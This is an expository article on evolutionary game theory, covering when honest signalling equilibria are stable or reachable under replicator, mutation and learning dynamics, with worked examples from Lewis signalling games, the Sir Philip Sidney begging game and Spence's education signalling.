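# Honest equilibria that are unstable under exploration and learning dynamics

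## When an honest equilibrium holds and when learning leaves it

In game theory, an honest equilibrium is a state in which agents' messages reveal what they know and no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Auction designers aim for such states, and biologists use them to explain why animals respond to one another's signals. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that no single member of an honest population gains by lying. It does not show whether a population that starts in another state will become honest, or whether an honest one will recover after a few members change their behaviour. Both depend on how agents learn or reproduce, which the equilibrium conditions do not specify.

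In the simplest setting, a sender observes some fact about the world, called the state, and sends one of several messages to a receiver, who sees only the message and then acts. Suppose a lookout sees either a leopard or an eagle and has two calls. If the lookout keeps one call for each animal, and listeners climb a tree on hearing the first and hide in a bush on hearing the second, the calls reveal the state and neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. The same is true if the lookout always gives the same call and the listeners ignore it. Game theorists call this second outcome a pooling equilibrium. Showing that an outcome is an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that it will happen.

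### Three conditions on an equilibrium

Write $u(s,t)$ for the payoff to strategy $s$ against strategy $t$. A strategy $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u(s^*,s^*) \ge u(s,s^*) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

A Nash equilibrium $s^*$ is strict if $u(s^*,s^*) > u(s,s^*)$ for every other strategy $s$, so that a lone deviator always does worse. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a condition between Nash and strict equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium strategy $s^*$ is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if $u(s^*,s) > u(s,s)$ for every other $s$ with $u(s,s^*) = u(s^*,s^*)$. A mutant that does as well as the residents against residents must therefore do worse than they do against mutants. If $\ge$ replaces $>$ in the ESS condition, the strategy is neutrally stable, which means that a mutant cannot take over but selection may not remove it.

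In games where players have different roles, such as sender and receiver, the middle condition is equivalent to the strong one. *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) explains that if each player is equally likely to take either role, the ESSs of the resulting game correspond exactly to the strict equilibria of the original. A state of a signalling game is therefore not an ESS if the sender or receiver has another strategy that does equally well.

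### Adding a process

The standard model of change is the replicator equation. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ the average payoff to that strategy and $\bar f$ the population's average payoff, then

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Strategies that earn more than average spread. The equation began as a model of reproduction, but *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* gives two further readings, as imitation of successful strategies and as a limiting case of reinforcement learning, which is why results about animal populations bear on learners. A strategy with share zero stays at zero. To let new behaviour in, *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) adds a mutation term:

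$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f) + \varepsilon\,(1 - n x_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of strategies and $\varepsilon$ a small rate. The new term pulls every share towards $1/n$, whatever the payoffs. Mutation need not be so even-handed. *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use* uses a matrix whose entries give the chance that someone who observes one type ends up acquiring another, and such a matrix could lean towards lying or away from it.

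Once a process is specified, "stable" can mean two things, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) distinguish in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. A state is Lyapunov stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close forever. It is asymptotically stable, or an attractor, if such a population also returns to it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is an even mix of the three moves. If the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, the population spirals into the even mix. If the two are equal, the population circles the mix forever, neither escaping nor returning. If the loss is larger, the population spirals away from the mix.

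In games with finitely many strategies, every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Neither converse holds. The more important failure for honesty is that a Nash equilibrium need not be stable.

Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, give about the smallest possible example. Strategy A earns 0 against anything. Strategy B earns 0 against A and 1 against B. A population of pure A is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone B-player also earns 0. Now let $x$ be the share of B. A B-player meets another B-player with probability $x$, so B earns $x$ on average, while the whole population averages $x \cdot x = x^2$. The replicator equation gives

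$$\dot x = x\,(x - x^2) = x^2(1-x),$$

which is positive for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Any amount of B, however small, grows until A is gone.

B grows slowly at first, though. Integration gives the time B needs to go from one share to another as the change in $\ln\frac{x}{1-x} - \frac{1}{x}$. B takes about 103 time units to go from 1% to one half, then fewer than 6 more to reach 99%. After the first 50 units B has only reached 2%, and an observer who stopped there could easily mistake the all-A state for a stable one. Starting from 0.1%, B takes about 1,005 units to reach one half. A strategy with a constant payoff advantage of 1 would go from 1% to one half in 4.6 units.

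With mutation, all-A is no longer even a rest point. For two strategies the equation becomes $\dot x = x^2(1-x) + \varepsilon(1-2x)$. The right-hand side is positive whenever $x$ is below one half, so there is no rest point near all-A either. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a population that starts with no B-players reaches an even split in about 160 time units.

A strict equilibrium behaves differently. Change the payoffs so that A also earns 1 against its own kind and 0 against B. Then

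$$\dot x = (2x-1)\,\bigl(x(1-x) - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

and for small $\varepsilon$ the two pure states merely shift inwards, to shares of roughly $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, and stay attractors. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* contains the general version: close to each strict equilibrium, a sufficiently low mutation rate leaves a stable rest point. "Sufficiently low" is doing some work here. In this little game the two attractors vanish once $\varepsilon$ exceeds one quarter, and the population settles at an even mix.

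### Repeated best response

Agents do not always adjust by small shifts in population share. They may look at what the others did last round and choose the best reply to it. If $g$ is the map from this round's behaviour to the next, an equilibrium is a fixed point, $g(x^*) = x^*$, and a small error $e$ becomes roughly $g'(x^*)\,e$ one round later. A slope smaller than 1 in size shrinks the error each round, so the equilibrium holds. A slope larger than 1 in size magnifies it, and play moves away. (With several quantities adjusting at once, the largest eigenvalue of the map takes the place of the slope.)

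In an invented example, a speaker exaggerates by some amount, a listener discounts by the same amount, and the speaker then exaggerates by $k$ times the discount. The honest outcome, with zero exaggeration and zero discount, is a fixed point for every $k$. If $k = 0.8$, an initial exaggeration of 10 points falls to about 1 after ten rounds, but if $k = 1.25$, it rises to about 93.

Slower learning can stop overshooting but not escalation. If agents move only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to their best reply, the slope changes from $k$ to $1 - \alpha + \alpha k$. Four firms that choose output against a linear demand curve have a slope of −1.5 and swing ever further from their equilibrium, but with half-steps the slope is −0.25 and they converge quickly. Escalation continues because a $k$ above 1 leaves the new slope above 1 for every $\alpha$. The firms' equilibrium is strict, yet they diverge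 with full steps, so the guarantee for strict equilibria in finite games under the replicator equation does not carry over to best-reply learners with a continuous range of choices.

### The case against relying on static concepts

Huttegger and Zollman's complaint is more about method than mathematics. A biologist who finds a puzzling behaviour wants to know why it persists and how it arose. Equilibrium analysis addresses the first question, but Huttegger and Zollman think researchers have too often taken it to answer the second as well. The method is attractive because an ESS is usually easier to find than the solution of a dynamical system, and finding one seems to require no assumptions about mutation, population size or who meets whom. Maynard Smith recognised exceptions, namely games with no ESS and games with more than one, but thought they would be obvious when they came up.

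The reply is that these failures may not be obvious. In some versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model of offspring that beg at a cost, honest signalling is the only ESS, yet most starting populations end up somewhere else. If an explanation makes honesty stable by making it hard to reach, it leaves unexplained how populations become honest, and this weakens its account of stability too. Huttegger and Zollman expect such failures to be common because games in which one party moves after another have many tied payoffs. If a sender never uses a certain message, the receiver's plan for answering it doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Equilibria of this kind come in connected sets, and none of them is an ESS, but some of these sets attract a large share of starting populations.

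The static concepts are still useful, and Huttegger and Zollman call them indispensable as a first step. Their own figures for what evolves also rest on an assumption, the replicator equation. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) shows how much that assumption can matter by comparing replicator learners with best-response learners in the following game, where $N$ is a large number and each row gives one action's payoff against actions 1, 2 and 3.

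| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | $1$ | $-N$ | $-1/N$ |
| Action 2 | $2-N^3$ | $2$ | $2$ |
| Action 3 | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

Actions 1 and 2 are both strict equilibria. From almost any mixed start, both have negative payoffs and the safe action 3 is the best reply. Best-response learners therefore move to action 3 until action 1 is very rare, when action 2 has a payoff of 2 and spreads through the population. Replicator learners instead compare their payoffs with the average. Action 2 does so badly against action 1 that it pulls the average below action 1's payoff, and action 1 grows until everyone plays it. As $N$ increases, the share of starting points from which the two rules lead to the same equilibrium approaches zero. Both equilibria pass every static test, so these tests can't be used to predict which one a population will reach. *Disc Game Dynamics*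 (2025) also argues that co-evolving systems call for dynamic solution concepts.

### Four situations

When someone reports that honesty "is an equilibrium but fails under learning", or simply that it fails, at least four different things could be happening.

Honesty may be a strict equilibrium but have a small basin of attraction, as in the stag hunt, which Sandholm (2007) uses as a standard example in *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Suppose two honest agents who meet earn 10 each, a guarded agent earns 9 against anyone, and an honest agent who meets a guarded one earns nothing. Honesty then spreads only if more than 90% of the population is already honest, so it recovers when 5% of agents are guarded but dies out when 15% are. Peer prediction, which pays reporters for agreeing with each other, raises a similar coordination problem.

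Honesty may be only weakly best, in which case drift erodes it. Suppose a shop would fight any rival that opened next door, so rivals stay away. While they do, the shop's willingness to fight doesn't affect its profits, so that willingness can decay unnoticed until entry becomes profitable. Honesty that rests on an unused threat to punish liars has the same weakness. Selection doesn't act on the threat while it fades, but quickly favors lying once the threat is too weak to deter it.

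Honesty may instead be a rest point that repels, as in the all-A population, the version of rock-paper-scissors with poor payoffs, and the speaker with $k = 1.25$. After a disturbance, agents move away simply by pursuing higher payoffs, with no need for a long period of drift first, though the departure can be slow enough to miss, as in the all-A case.

In the last situation honesty is not an equilibrium, because a lone liar gains immediately. This is easy to miss in a simulation, because a wholly honest population is always a rest point of the replicator equation. The equation cannot introduce a strategy that is absent, so the population stays honest until someone adds a liar. A slower learning rate only delays the spread of lying, and preventing it requires changing the payoffs.

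### Mutation, exploration and fine-tuning

Mutation, a learner's exploration and the fine-tuning of a model all displace a system from its current state, so a state that cannot survive small displacements is at risk from all three. They differ in where the displacement comes from and what else it changes.

Unlike mutation as defined here, exploration often depends on payoffs. Under the logit rule that Sandholm describes, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\pi/\eta)$, where $\pi$ is the action's payoff and $\eta$ is a noise level. With $\eta$ at 0.2, the agent lies in about 0.7% of choices if lying yields 1 unit less than honesty, and in about 38% if it yields 0.1 less. This kind of exploration therefore disrupts honesty most when honesty is only slightly better than the alternative. A learner can also reduce exploration over time.

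Random trials can also help. In rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses, any positive mutation rate turns the circling into a spiral towards the equilibrium. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) studies this kind of effect using a parameter for mutation strength. In signalling, *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which learning errors move populations out of half-informative states. Trials also break ties between strategies, in either direction. If rivals sometimes open next door by mistake, the shop has to fight, finds that fighting costs more than sharing the market, and gives up the threat sooner than it would through drift alone. Where catching a liar benefits the catcher, occasional lies told by mistake would give people a reason to keep checking.

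*Maynard Smith revisited* points out that the replicator equation with mutation only moves agents among strategies that the modeller listed at the start. A learner with a richer set of actions may find an unlisted lie, and a proof that honesty beats the listed lies does not show that honesty beats the new one.

The analogy with mutation is weakest for fine-tuning. Mutation in the replicator equation changes the shares $x_i$ but not the payoffs, and a theorem about returning to equilibrium assumes that the payoffs stay fixed. Fine-tuning pushes the model in a particular direction, and new rewards can change the payoffs too. A strict equilibrium survives this if the change is small enough. If honesty beats every unilateral deviation by at least $\delta > 0$, and the new rewards shift each payoff by less than $\delta/2$, honesty remains a strict equilibrium. If honesty was only tied for best,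 $\delta$ is zero, and an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can give lying a higher payoff.

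## Signals between parties who want the same thing

The lookout and its listeners all do well when the listeners respond to the right animal, so neither side has a reason to deceive the other. The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969 to explain how signals acquire meaning by convention. A Lewis signalling game has $N$ states, $N$ acts and $N$ signals that initially have no meaning. Each state has one correct act, and the sender and receiver both earn 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

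Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the sender uses signal $j$ in state $i$, and $q_{ji}$ the probability that the receiver answers signal $j$ with act $i$. If the states are equally likely, each player expects to earn

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,q_{ji}.$$

This reaches 1 when the sender has a different signal for each state and the receiver decodes them all correctly. Lewis called such a pair of strategies a signalling system. The first state can take any of $N$ signals, the second any of the remaining $N-1$, and so on, so there are $N!$ systems. That is two for two states, six for three and 40,320 for eight.

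Signalling systems are the honest equilibria of this game and its only strict equilibria. A player who mixes between strategies at an equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so a strict equilibrium has no mixing. If the sender uses one signal for two states, some other signal goes unused, and the receiver can change its response to that signal without changing its payoff. The sender must therefore use all $N$ signals, and the receiver has exactly one best reply. Because the ESSs of a game with two roles correspond to its strict equilibria, the signalling systems are also the only ESSs.

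In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". He later took this back in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, because learning can fail to reach any of the $N!$ signaling systems.

### Two states

With two equally likely states, the original claim holds. Suppose all receivers ignore the signals, and so are right half the time, while a share $x$ of senders use one code and the rest use the reverse code. A receiver who starts to read signals by the first code is right with probability $x$, and one who reads by the second is right with probability $1-x$. Unless $x$ is exactly one half, one of these two receivers is right more than half the time. As receivers of that type spread, senders who use the matching code do better too. The average payoff rises along every path of the replicator equation, which rules out cycles, and almost every starting population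 ends at a signalling system.

Now suppose one state has probability $p$ greater than one half. Receivers who always choose the act for that state earn $p$, so reading by the first code does better only if $x > p$, and reading by the second only if $x < 1-p$. At $p = 0.9$, ignoring the signals is the best reply whenever between 10% and 90% of senders use the first code. Senders then earn the same whichever code they use, so these mixes form a line of equilibria, each with a payoff of 0.9 out of a possible 1. In Skyrms's version of the example, half the senders always send the first signal and half always send the second, and the payoff of a receiver who began to act on the signals would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. In general, acting on the signals does better than ignoring them only if some signal makes the rare state more likely than the common one. At $p = 0.9$, senders would have to use that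 signal more than nine times as often in the rare state as in the common one.

In *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) find that under the replicator equation, a population that starts near an interior point of this line stays near it, and a set of starting populations with positive measure ends up on the line. Signalling systems are still attractors, but their basins no longer cover almost all starting populations.

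Pooling becomes more likely as $p$ rises, but it also reduces payoffs less. The exception is a rare state in which a mistake is very harmful, such as the arrival of a predator. The outcome then depends on each state's probability multiplied by its stakes. If the rare state occurs 10% of the time and a correct response to it is worth nine times as much, the game behaves as if the two states were equally likely.

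### Three states

With three states, learning can fail even when all are equally likely. In partial pooling, for example, the sender uses signal A in both state 1 and state 2, and in state 3 sends B with probability $x$ and C otherwise. The receiver answers B and C with act 3, and answers A with act 1 with probability $y$ and with act 2 otherwise. The pair succeeds always in state 3 and half the time on average in the other two states, for a payoff of 2/3.

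The obvious remedy is to reserve B for state 2, but a sender who does this alone earns $(1+y)/3$, because the receivers still answer B with act 3. A receiver who alone takes A to mean state 1 and B to mean state 2 earns $(2-x)/3$. If $x$ and $y$ are both one half, each innovator's payoff drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Senders and receivers can each make the change alone without loss only in a corner case such as $x=0$ and $y=1$, where no sender uses B and no receiver chooses act 2. There, a few innovators on each side do as well as everyone else against the existing population and better against each other, so they spread.

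Each combination of $x$ and $y$ is an equilibrium, so the partial pooling equilibria form a square, whose interior attracts a set of starting points of positive measure. Skyrms reports simulations by Kevin Zollman in which 4.7% of populations ended in partial pooling and the rest in signalling systems. None ended in total pooling, where the payoff is 1/3. The possible loss grows with the number of states, $N$, because some partial pooling equilibria that Hofbauer and Huttegger describe earn only $2/N$.

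### How mutation breaks up pooling

A line or square of equilibria is fragile because selection does not hold a population at any particular point on it. In the two-state case, adding mutation at a small rate $\varepsilon$ among senders and $\delta$ among receivers reduces the line to a single resting point, however low the rates. While receivers ignore the signals, all senders earn the same, so only mutation changes the mix of senders, and it pulls the mix towards even.

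Whether the population stays at that point depends on the few receivers who do read signals, whom mutation keeps supplying. Hofbauer and Huttegger first solve a simplified game, in which senders use one of the two codes and receivers either read by one of the codes or always choose the likelier act. Near the resting point, each kind of reader makes up about $2\delta/(2p-1)$ of the receivers. Suppose the share of senders who use the first code rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12+\xi$. Receivers who read by that code now do slightly better than the other readers, and their lead grows to about $8\delta\xi/(2p-1)^2$. That lead in turn rewards senders for using the first code, which pushes $\xi$ up at a rate of $2\delta\xi/(2p-1)^2$, while mutation among senders pulls it back at a rate of $2\varepsilon\xi$. The push is stronger, and pooling is unstable, if

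$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} > (2p-1)^2.$$

Since the right-hand side is below 1, equal mutation rates are always enough in the simplified game. The full game also has senders who send the same signal in both states and receivers who always choose the act for the rarer state. Mutation keeps about half the senders near the resting point in the first of these groups, and pooling is harder to escape. It survives as an attractor if

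$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} < \frac{2(1-2p)^2}{1-2p+2p^2}.$$

The table gives the ratio of receiver to sender mutation above which pooling becomes unstable.

| Probability of the likelier state | Simplified game | Full game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.96 |

In the full game with equal mutation rates, a little mutation sends almost every population to a signalling system if $p$ is below about 0.79, but some populations stay in pooling if $p$ is higher. If receivers mutate at least twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable for every $p$ below 1. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) count equal rates among the cases that guarantee signalling, but this is true in general only of the simplified game. Hofbauer and Huttegger also prove that almost every population in the simplified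 game reaches signalling once pooling is unstable. For the full game, they rely on simulations to rule out other resting points.

The direction of the ratio matters because variation among receivers means that some will respond to signals, which gives senders a reason to use a consistent code, whereas variation among senders makes the code less consistent and works against honesty. Hofbauer and Huttegger give the example of a receiving species with much longer generations than the sending species, which may respond too slowly for communication to start.

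The game between the shop and the rivals it threatens to fight has the same structure. If the players have only one code available, a receiver who ignores signals is like a rival that stays away, and a sender who departs from the code is like a shop that would fight. Pooling then survives if $\delta/\varepsilon$ is below $1-2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.4 at $p=0.9$. Above that threshold, rivals open by mistake often enough to wear down the threat.

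For three equally likely states, *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* gives a similar but less complete result. Each player has 27 strategies, which makes the full system too large to analyse, so the proof tracks the choice in each state and after each signal separately. It finds a resting point near the centre of each partial-pooling square and shows that this point is unstable at any small mutation rates, whatever their ratio. The proof does not exclude other resting points, though a numerical search with similar rates for both sides found no stable ones except near the signalling systems. In simulations that Skyrms reports, with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, every population reached a signalling system. Even then, a mutation rate of 1% on each side makes senders and receivers each err about 2% of the time, so communication succeeds in about 96% of cases.

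Like mutation, non-random encounters and small population size can help a population escape pooling. With state probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, Skyrms finds that even the most resistant pooling state becomes unstable if agents meet their own type in about 45% of encounters and a random partner in the rest. Christina Pawlowitsch studied a model in which one agent at a time dies and is replaced by a copy of another, with agents who earn higher payoffs more likely to be copied. She showed that when selection is weak, every strategy except signalling systems has some mutant with a better than chance prospect of replacing it.

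### Two players who learn from success

Two individuals can also learn a code by repeating whatever has worked. *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, models this with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked with signals, and the receiver has one for each signal, holding balls marked with acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates, and puts it back. After a success, each also adds another ball of the same kind. If the sender's urn for state 1 starts with one ball for signal A and one for signal B, and A succeeds, the chance of using A in that state rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

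For two equally likely states, Argiento and colleagues prove that the success rate approaches 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges half the time. Let $x_{1A}$ be the share of the sender's balls that are in the urn for state 1 and carry signal A, and define the other shares in the same way. The quantity

$$Q = x_{1A}x_{2B} - x_{1B}x_{2A}$$

is zero when the sender uses the signals in the same proportions in both states, as in pooling. Whenever chance makes $Q$ positive, learning tends to increase it, and whenever chance makes it negative, learning tends to decrease it. The random draws keep disturbing $Q$, and the probability that the players settle on pooling is zero.

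Argiento and colleagues left open whether learners could settle on partial pooling with three states. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) showed in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that they can. For any number of equally likely states and signals, the expected payoff rises on average and converges. Hu and colleagues link a state to a signal if the sender keeps using that signal in that state. Learning has a positive probability of ending in any pattern where every state and signal is linked and each connected group has only one state or only one signal. With two states, only the signalling systems fit this description, but with three, partial pooling fits too.

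Simulations can estimate these probabilities, which the theorem doesn't give. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the urn model for a million plays per run and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 0.8. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Longer runs hardly helped. With four states, 19 of 100 runs still failed after 100 million plays. Runs also did worse when the states weren't equally likely. In the three-state game, 92 of 100 runs reached perfect signalling when the states were equally likely, 42 when one state had probability 0.5, and none when it had probability 0.8.

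The theorem of Hu and colleagues implies that runs can settle below a success rate of one half with positive probability, even when there are as many signals as states. With five of each, for example, four states can end up sharing one signal while the fifth uses the other four, for a success rate of 2/5. Barrett never saw a run settle below one half and conjectured that none would if there were at least as many signals as states, but such outcomes may be too rare to appear in a few hundred runs.

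People show a similar pattern. In *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups quickly settled on meanings for signals in the basic game, but were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or the states were not equally likely. Barrett had found that a learning model fitted to human behaviour reached a success rate above 0.99 in all 617 runs of a three-state game, but each run lasted ten million plays, far longer than any laboratory session.

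Random variation mostly helps honesty in this game because the players' interests coincide. A chance step towards a shared code rewards both players, so both repeat it, and neither can gain by exploiting the other's trust. But the variation has to be large enough to disturb habits. When Barrett multiplied the weight of each kind of ball by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after every play, all 100 runs approached perfect signalling with three, four and eight states. Adding noise only to the sender's signals did not help, because one chance success barely changes an urn that already holds hundreds of thousands of balls. Removing balls after failures also let players abandon a poor code. With four states, removing one ball per failure raised the share of successful runs from 78.1% to 99.2%, but removing two lowered it to 76.0%, because players then lost good habits along with bad ones.

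## Costly begging signals in the Sir Philip Sidney game

In Lewis's games the sender never gains by misleading the receiver, but a chick begging its parent for food sometimes does. Hungry and well-fed chicks both benefit from another worm, though the parent would rather not give one to a well-fed chick. If begging did not itself reduce a chick's fitness, well-fed chicks could beg as hard as hungry ones, and the parent would learn nothing from their begging.

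In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle. He argued that signals between parties with conflicting interests stay honest because they are costly, and the cost is worth bearing only for those whose message is true. John Maynard Smith turned the idea into a small game in 1991 and named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the Elizabethan statesman who, lying wounded after a battle, is supposed to have given his water to a comrade in greater need.

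### When honest begging is an equilibrium

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes the players as a parent and a child. The parent holds one indivisible resource. The child is needy with probability $m$ and healthy otherwise, and only the child knows which. It can signal at a cost $c$ or stay silent at no cost. The parent sees whether the child signals, then gives the resource or keeps it.

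A child that gets the resource has fitness 1. Without it, a needy child loses $a$ and a healthy child loses the smaller amount $b$. The parent has fitness 1 if it keeps the resource and $1-d$ if it gives it away. Each one's payoff is its inclusive fitness, which is its own fitness plus the other's multiplied by their relatedness $k$.

Suppose the parent knows that the child is needy. Giving yields $1-d+k$ and keeping yields $1+k(1-a)$, so giving is at least as good if $ka \ge d$. With a healthy child, keeping is at least as good if $d \ge kb$. A parent therefore wants to give to needy children only, and will follow an honest signal, if

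$$a \ge \frac{d}{k} \ge b.$$

Now suppose the parent gives only when it sees a signal. A needy child earns $1-c+k(1-d)$ by signalling and $1-a+k$ by staying silent, so it signals if $a \ge c+kd$. A healthy child stays silent if $c+kd \ge b$. Together,

$$a \ge c+kd \ge b.$$

If all four inequalities are strict, honest signalling is a strict equilibrium. When $b > kd$, a healthy child wants the resource even after counting the harm to its parent, so the second condition requires a signal cost of at least $b-kd$, which is a simple case of the handicap principle.

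Suppose $a=0.8$, $b=0.3$, $d=0.2$ and $k=0.5$, and 10% of children are needy. The parent wants to give only to needy children, because $d/k=0.4$ lies between $b$ and $a$. Honest signalling requires a signal cost between $b-kd=0.2$ and $a-kd=0.7$. Below 0.2, healthy children would signal too, and above 0.7, even needy children would not signal.

The share of needy children appears in neither condition, but it matters for the rival equilibrium, in which no child signals and the parent acts on what it expects of the average child. A child without the resource loses 0.35 on average, which the parent counts as 0.175. Giving the resource away reduces the parent's own payoff by 0.2, so the parent keeps it. If more than 20% of children were needy, the parent would give to every child without a signal.

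Silence can be better than honest signalling, as Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (1997). In the example, the parent does worse with honest signals than with silence whenever the signal costs more than 0.4, because it shares the cost of its child's begging. If more than a third of children were needy, both would do better if the parent always gave than with even the least costly honest signal. In a version where need and signal strength vary continuously, with fitnesses spread evenly between 0 and 1, they found that both players are worse off with costly signals whenever relatedness is below about 0.816, and parents and offspring are usually related by one half.

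### Half-honest begging

If the signal costs only 0.1, honesty is no longer an equilibrium, but signals can still convey some information. Kane and Zollman describe a chain of best responses that never settles. With the example's numbers, the chain goes as follows.

1. While only needy children signal, a parent that answers a signal gains $ka-d=0.2$, so parents learn to answer.
2. Once parents answer, a healthy child that signals gains $b-kd-c=0.1$, so healthy children start to signal.
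3. When every child signals, the signal carries no information. Giving returns 0.175 at a cost of 0.2, and parents stop answering.
4. When parents ignore signals, each one wastes 0.1. Children that always signal pay this every time, while honest children pay it only when needy, so honest children gain ground and parents have reason to answer again.

Between these extremes lies a hybrid equilibrium, in which some senders lie, some receivers ignore the signal, and some information still gets through. Healthy children must be indifferent between signalling and silence, which requires parents to answer a share

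$$\frac{c}{b-kd}=\frac{0.1}{0.2}=\frac12$$

of all signals. Parents must be indifferent between answering and ignoring, which requires a share

$$\frac{m(ka-d)}{(1-m)(d-kb)}=\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.9\times0.05}=\frac49$$

of healthy children to signal falsely. Half of all children then signal, and one signaller in five is needy, compared with one child in ten overall. A silent child is certainly healthy.

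The signal's cost does not appear in the second formula, so healthy children lie equally often as the cost rises from 0.1 towards 0.2, although parents answer more signals. Lying stops only when the cost passes the threshold for honesty. Greater need among children, or closer relatedness, makes lying more common, because parents can tolerate more false signals before they do better by ignoring every signal.

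The table gives average inclusive fitness in the example.

| Outcome | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, parent keeps the resource | 1.325 | 1.150 |
| Hybrid, signal costs 0.1 | 1.300 | 1.175 |
| Honest, signal costs 0.2 | 1.335 | 1.200 |
| Honest, signal costs 0.7 | 1.310 | 1.150 |

The parent does worse in the hybrid equilibrium than it would if the offspring never begged, because false signals cancel what it would gain from the true ones and it still shares the cost of begging.

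When parents and children evolve as separate populations under the replicator dynamics, a mix of honest and always-signalling children and of responsive and unresponsive parents circles the hybrid equilibrium in closed loops, as in rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses, without spiralling inwards. Over a full loop, parents answer half of all signals on average, and at that rate a needy child gains 0.25 by signalling. A small group of children that never signal therefore dies out, even though they do best while parents ignore signals. The loops as a set attract nearby populations, although no single point on them does.

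### How often populations become honest

Honest signalling can start only if a needy child gains by signalling before the whole population does so. For that, the probability that parents give must be at least $c/(a-kd)$ higher after a signal than after silence. This margin rises with the signal's cost, so a cost that protects honesty once it exists also makes it harder to establish. In the example, the margin is 14 percentage points for a signal that costs 0.1, 29 points for one that costs 0.2 and 86 points for one that costs 0.6.

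In Huttegger and Zollman's 2010 simulations, fewer than 20% of random starting populations became honest in some games where honesty was the only strict equilibrium. Even clones, whose interests don't conflict, often failed to communicate, especially when one state was much more likely than the other, as also happens in Lewis's signaling game.

That study used particular payoffs, so Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 games at random from those in which honesty is an equilibrium despite a conflict of interest. They ran each game from 1,000 random starting populations for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, honesty had an extremely small basin of attraction, and the basin tended to shrink as the signal's cost rose. They then drew 1,000 more games in which the signal's cost was too low for honesty but a hybrid equilibrium existed. Populations reached the hybrid equilibrium much more often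 than they had reached honesty in the first sample. They reached it most often when the signal's cost was low but not close to zero. When the cost is near zero, parents in the hybrid equilibrium respond to hardly any signals, so it is very close to silence.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the games in the second sample differ from those in the first in more than the signal's cost, because a hybrid equilibrium also requires that an uninformed parent prefers to keep the resource. Second, Kane and Zollman ran the second sample for 50,000 generations, because change near the hybrid equilibrium is slow.

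Their next experiment removes both problems. They gave children a choice of two signals in the same game, only one of them costly enough to sustain honesty, and ran every population for 50,000 generations. In the example, the signals could cost 0.25 and 0.1. The possible outcomes then include honesty with the costlier signal, hybrid begging with the less costly one, and silence. In the vast majority of 1,000 random games, the hybrid equilibrium had a larger basin of attraction than honesty. Honesty had the larger basin only when both signals had very low costs.

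Randomly drawn payoffs don't necessarily match those in nature. Kane and Zollman drew each value uniformly between 0 and 1, subject to the conditions for the equilibria, so many of their honest signals cost much more than honesty requires. A species whose signals can become less costly over time might do better. Their model also leaves out mutation and chance, but they cite later work by Huttegger and Zollman on a similar game, where mutation made the hybrid equilibrium more important.

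### Degrees as signals

The economist Michael Spence had described much the same problem in 1973, with workers in place of chicks and employers who can't observe the workers' ability. If education is harder for less able workers, a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing. Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, asked whether learners would reach this outcome.

In Wagner's version, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. Education at level $e$ costs the less able workers $e$ and the more able $e/2$. If employers take education as proof of ability, it raises the wage by 1. Less able workers then go without it only if $e$ is above 1, and more able workers want it as long as $e$ is below 2. Between these limits, an honest market, where only the more able workers buy education, is a strict equilibrium. So is a market where nobody buys education and every employer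 offers the average wage.

To make the dynamics manageable, Wagner limited the game to three strategies for workers and two for employers. Workers either never bought education, always bought it, or bought it only if they had high ability. Employers either ignored education or took it at face value. The honest equilibrium had a small basin of attraction under both the replicator dynamics and best-response learning. The same calculation applies here as in the begging game. A high-ability worker pays at least 0.5 for a degree that raises the wage by 1, so buying education is worthwhile only if more than half of employers take it at face value.

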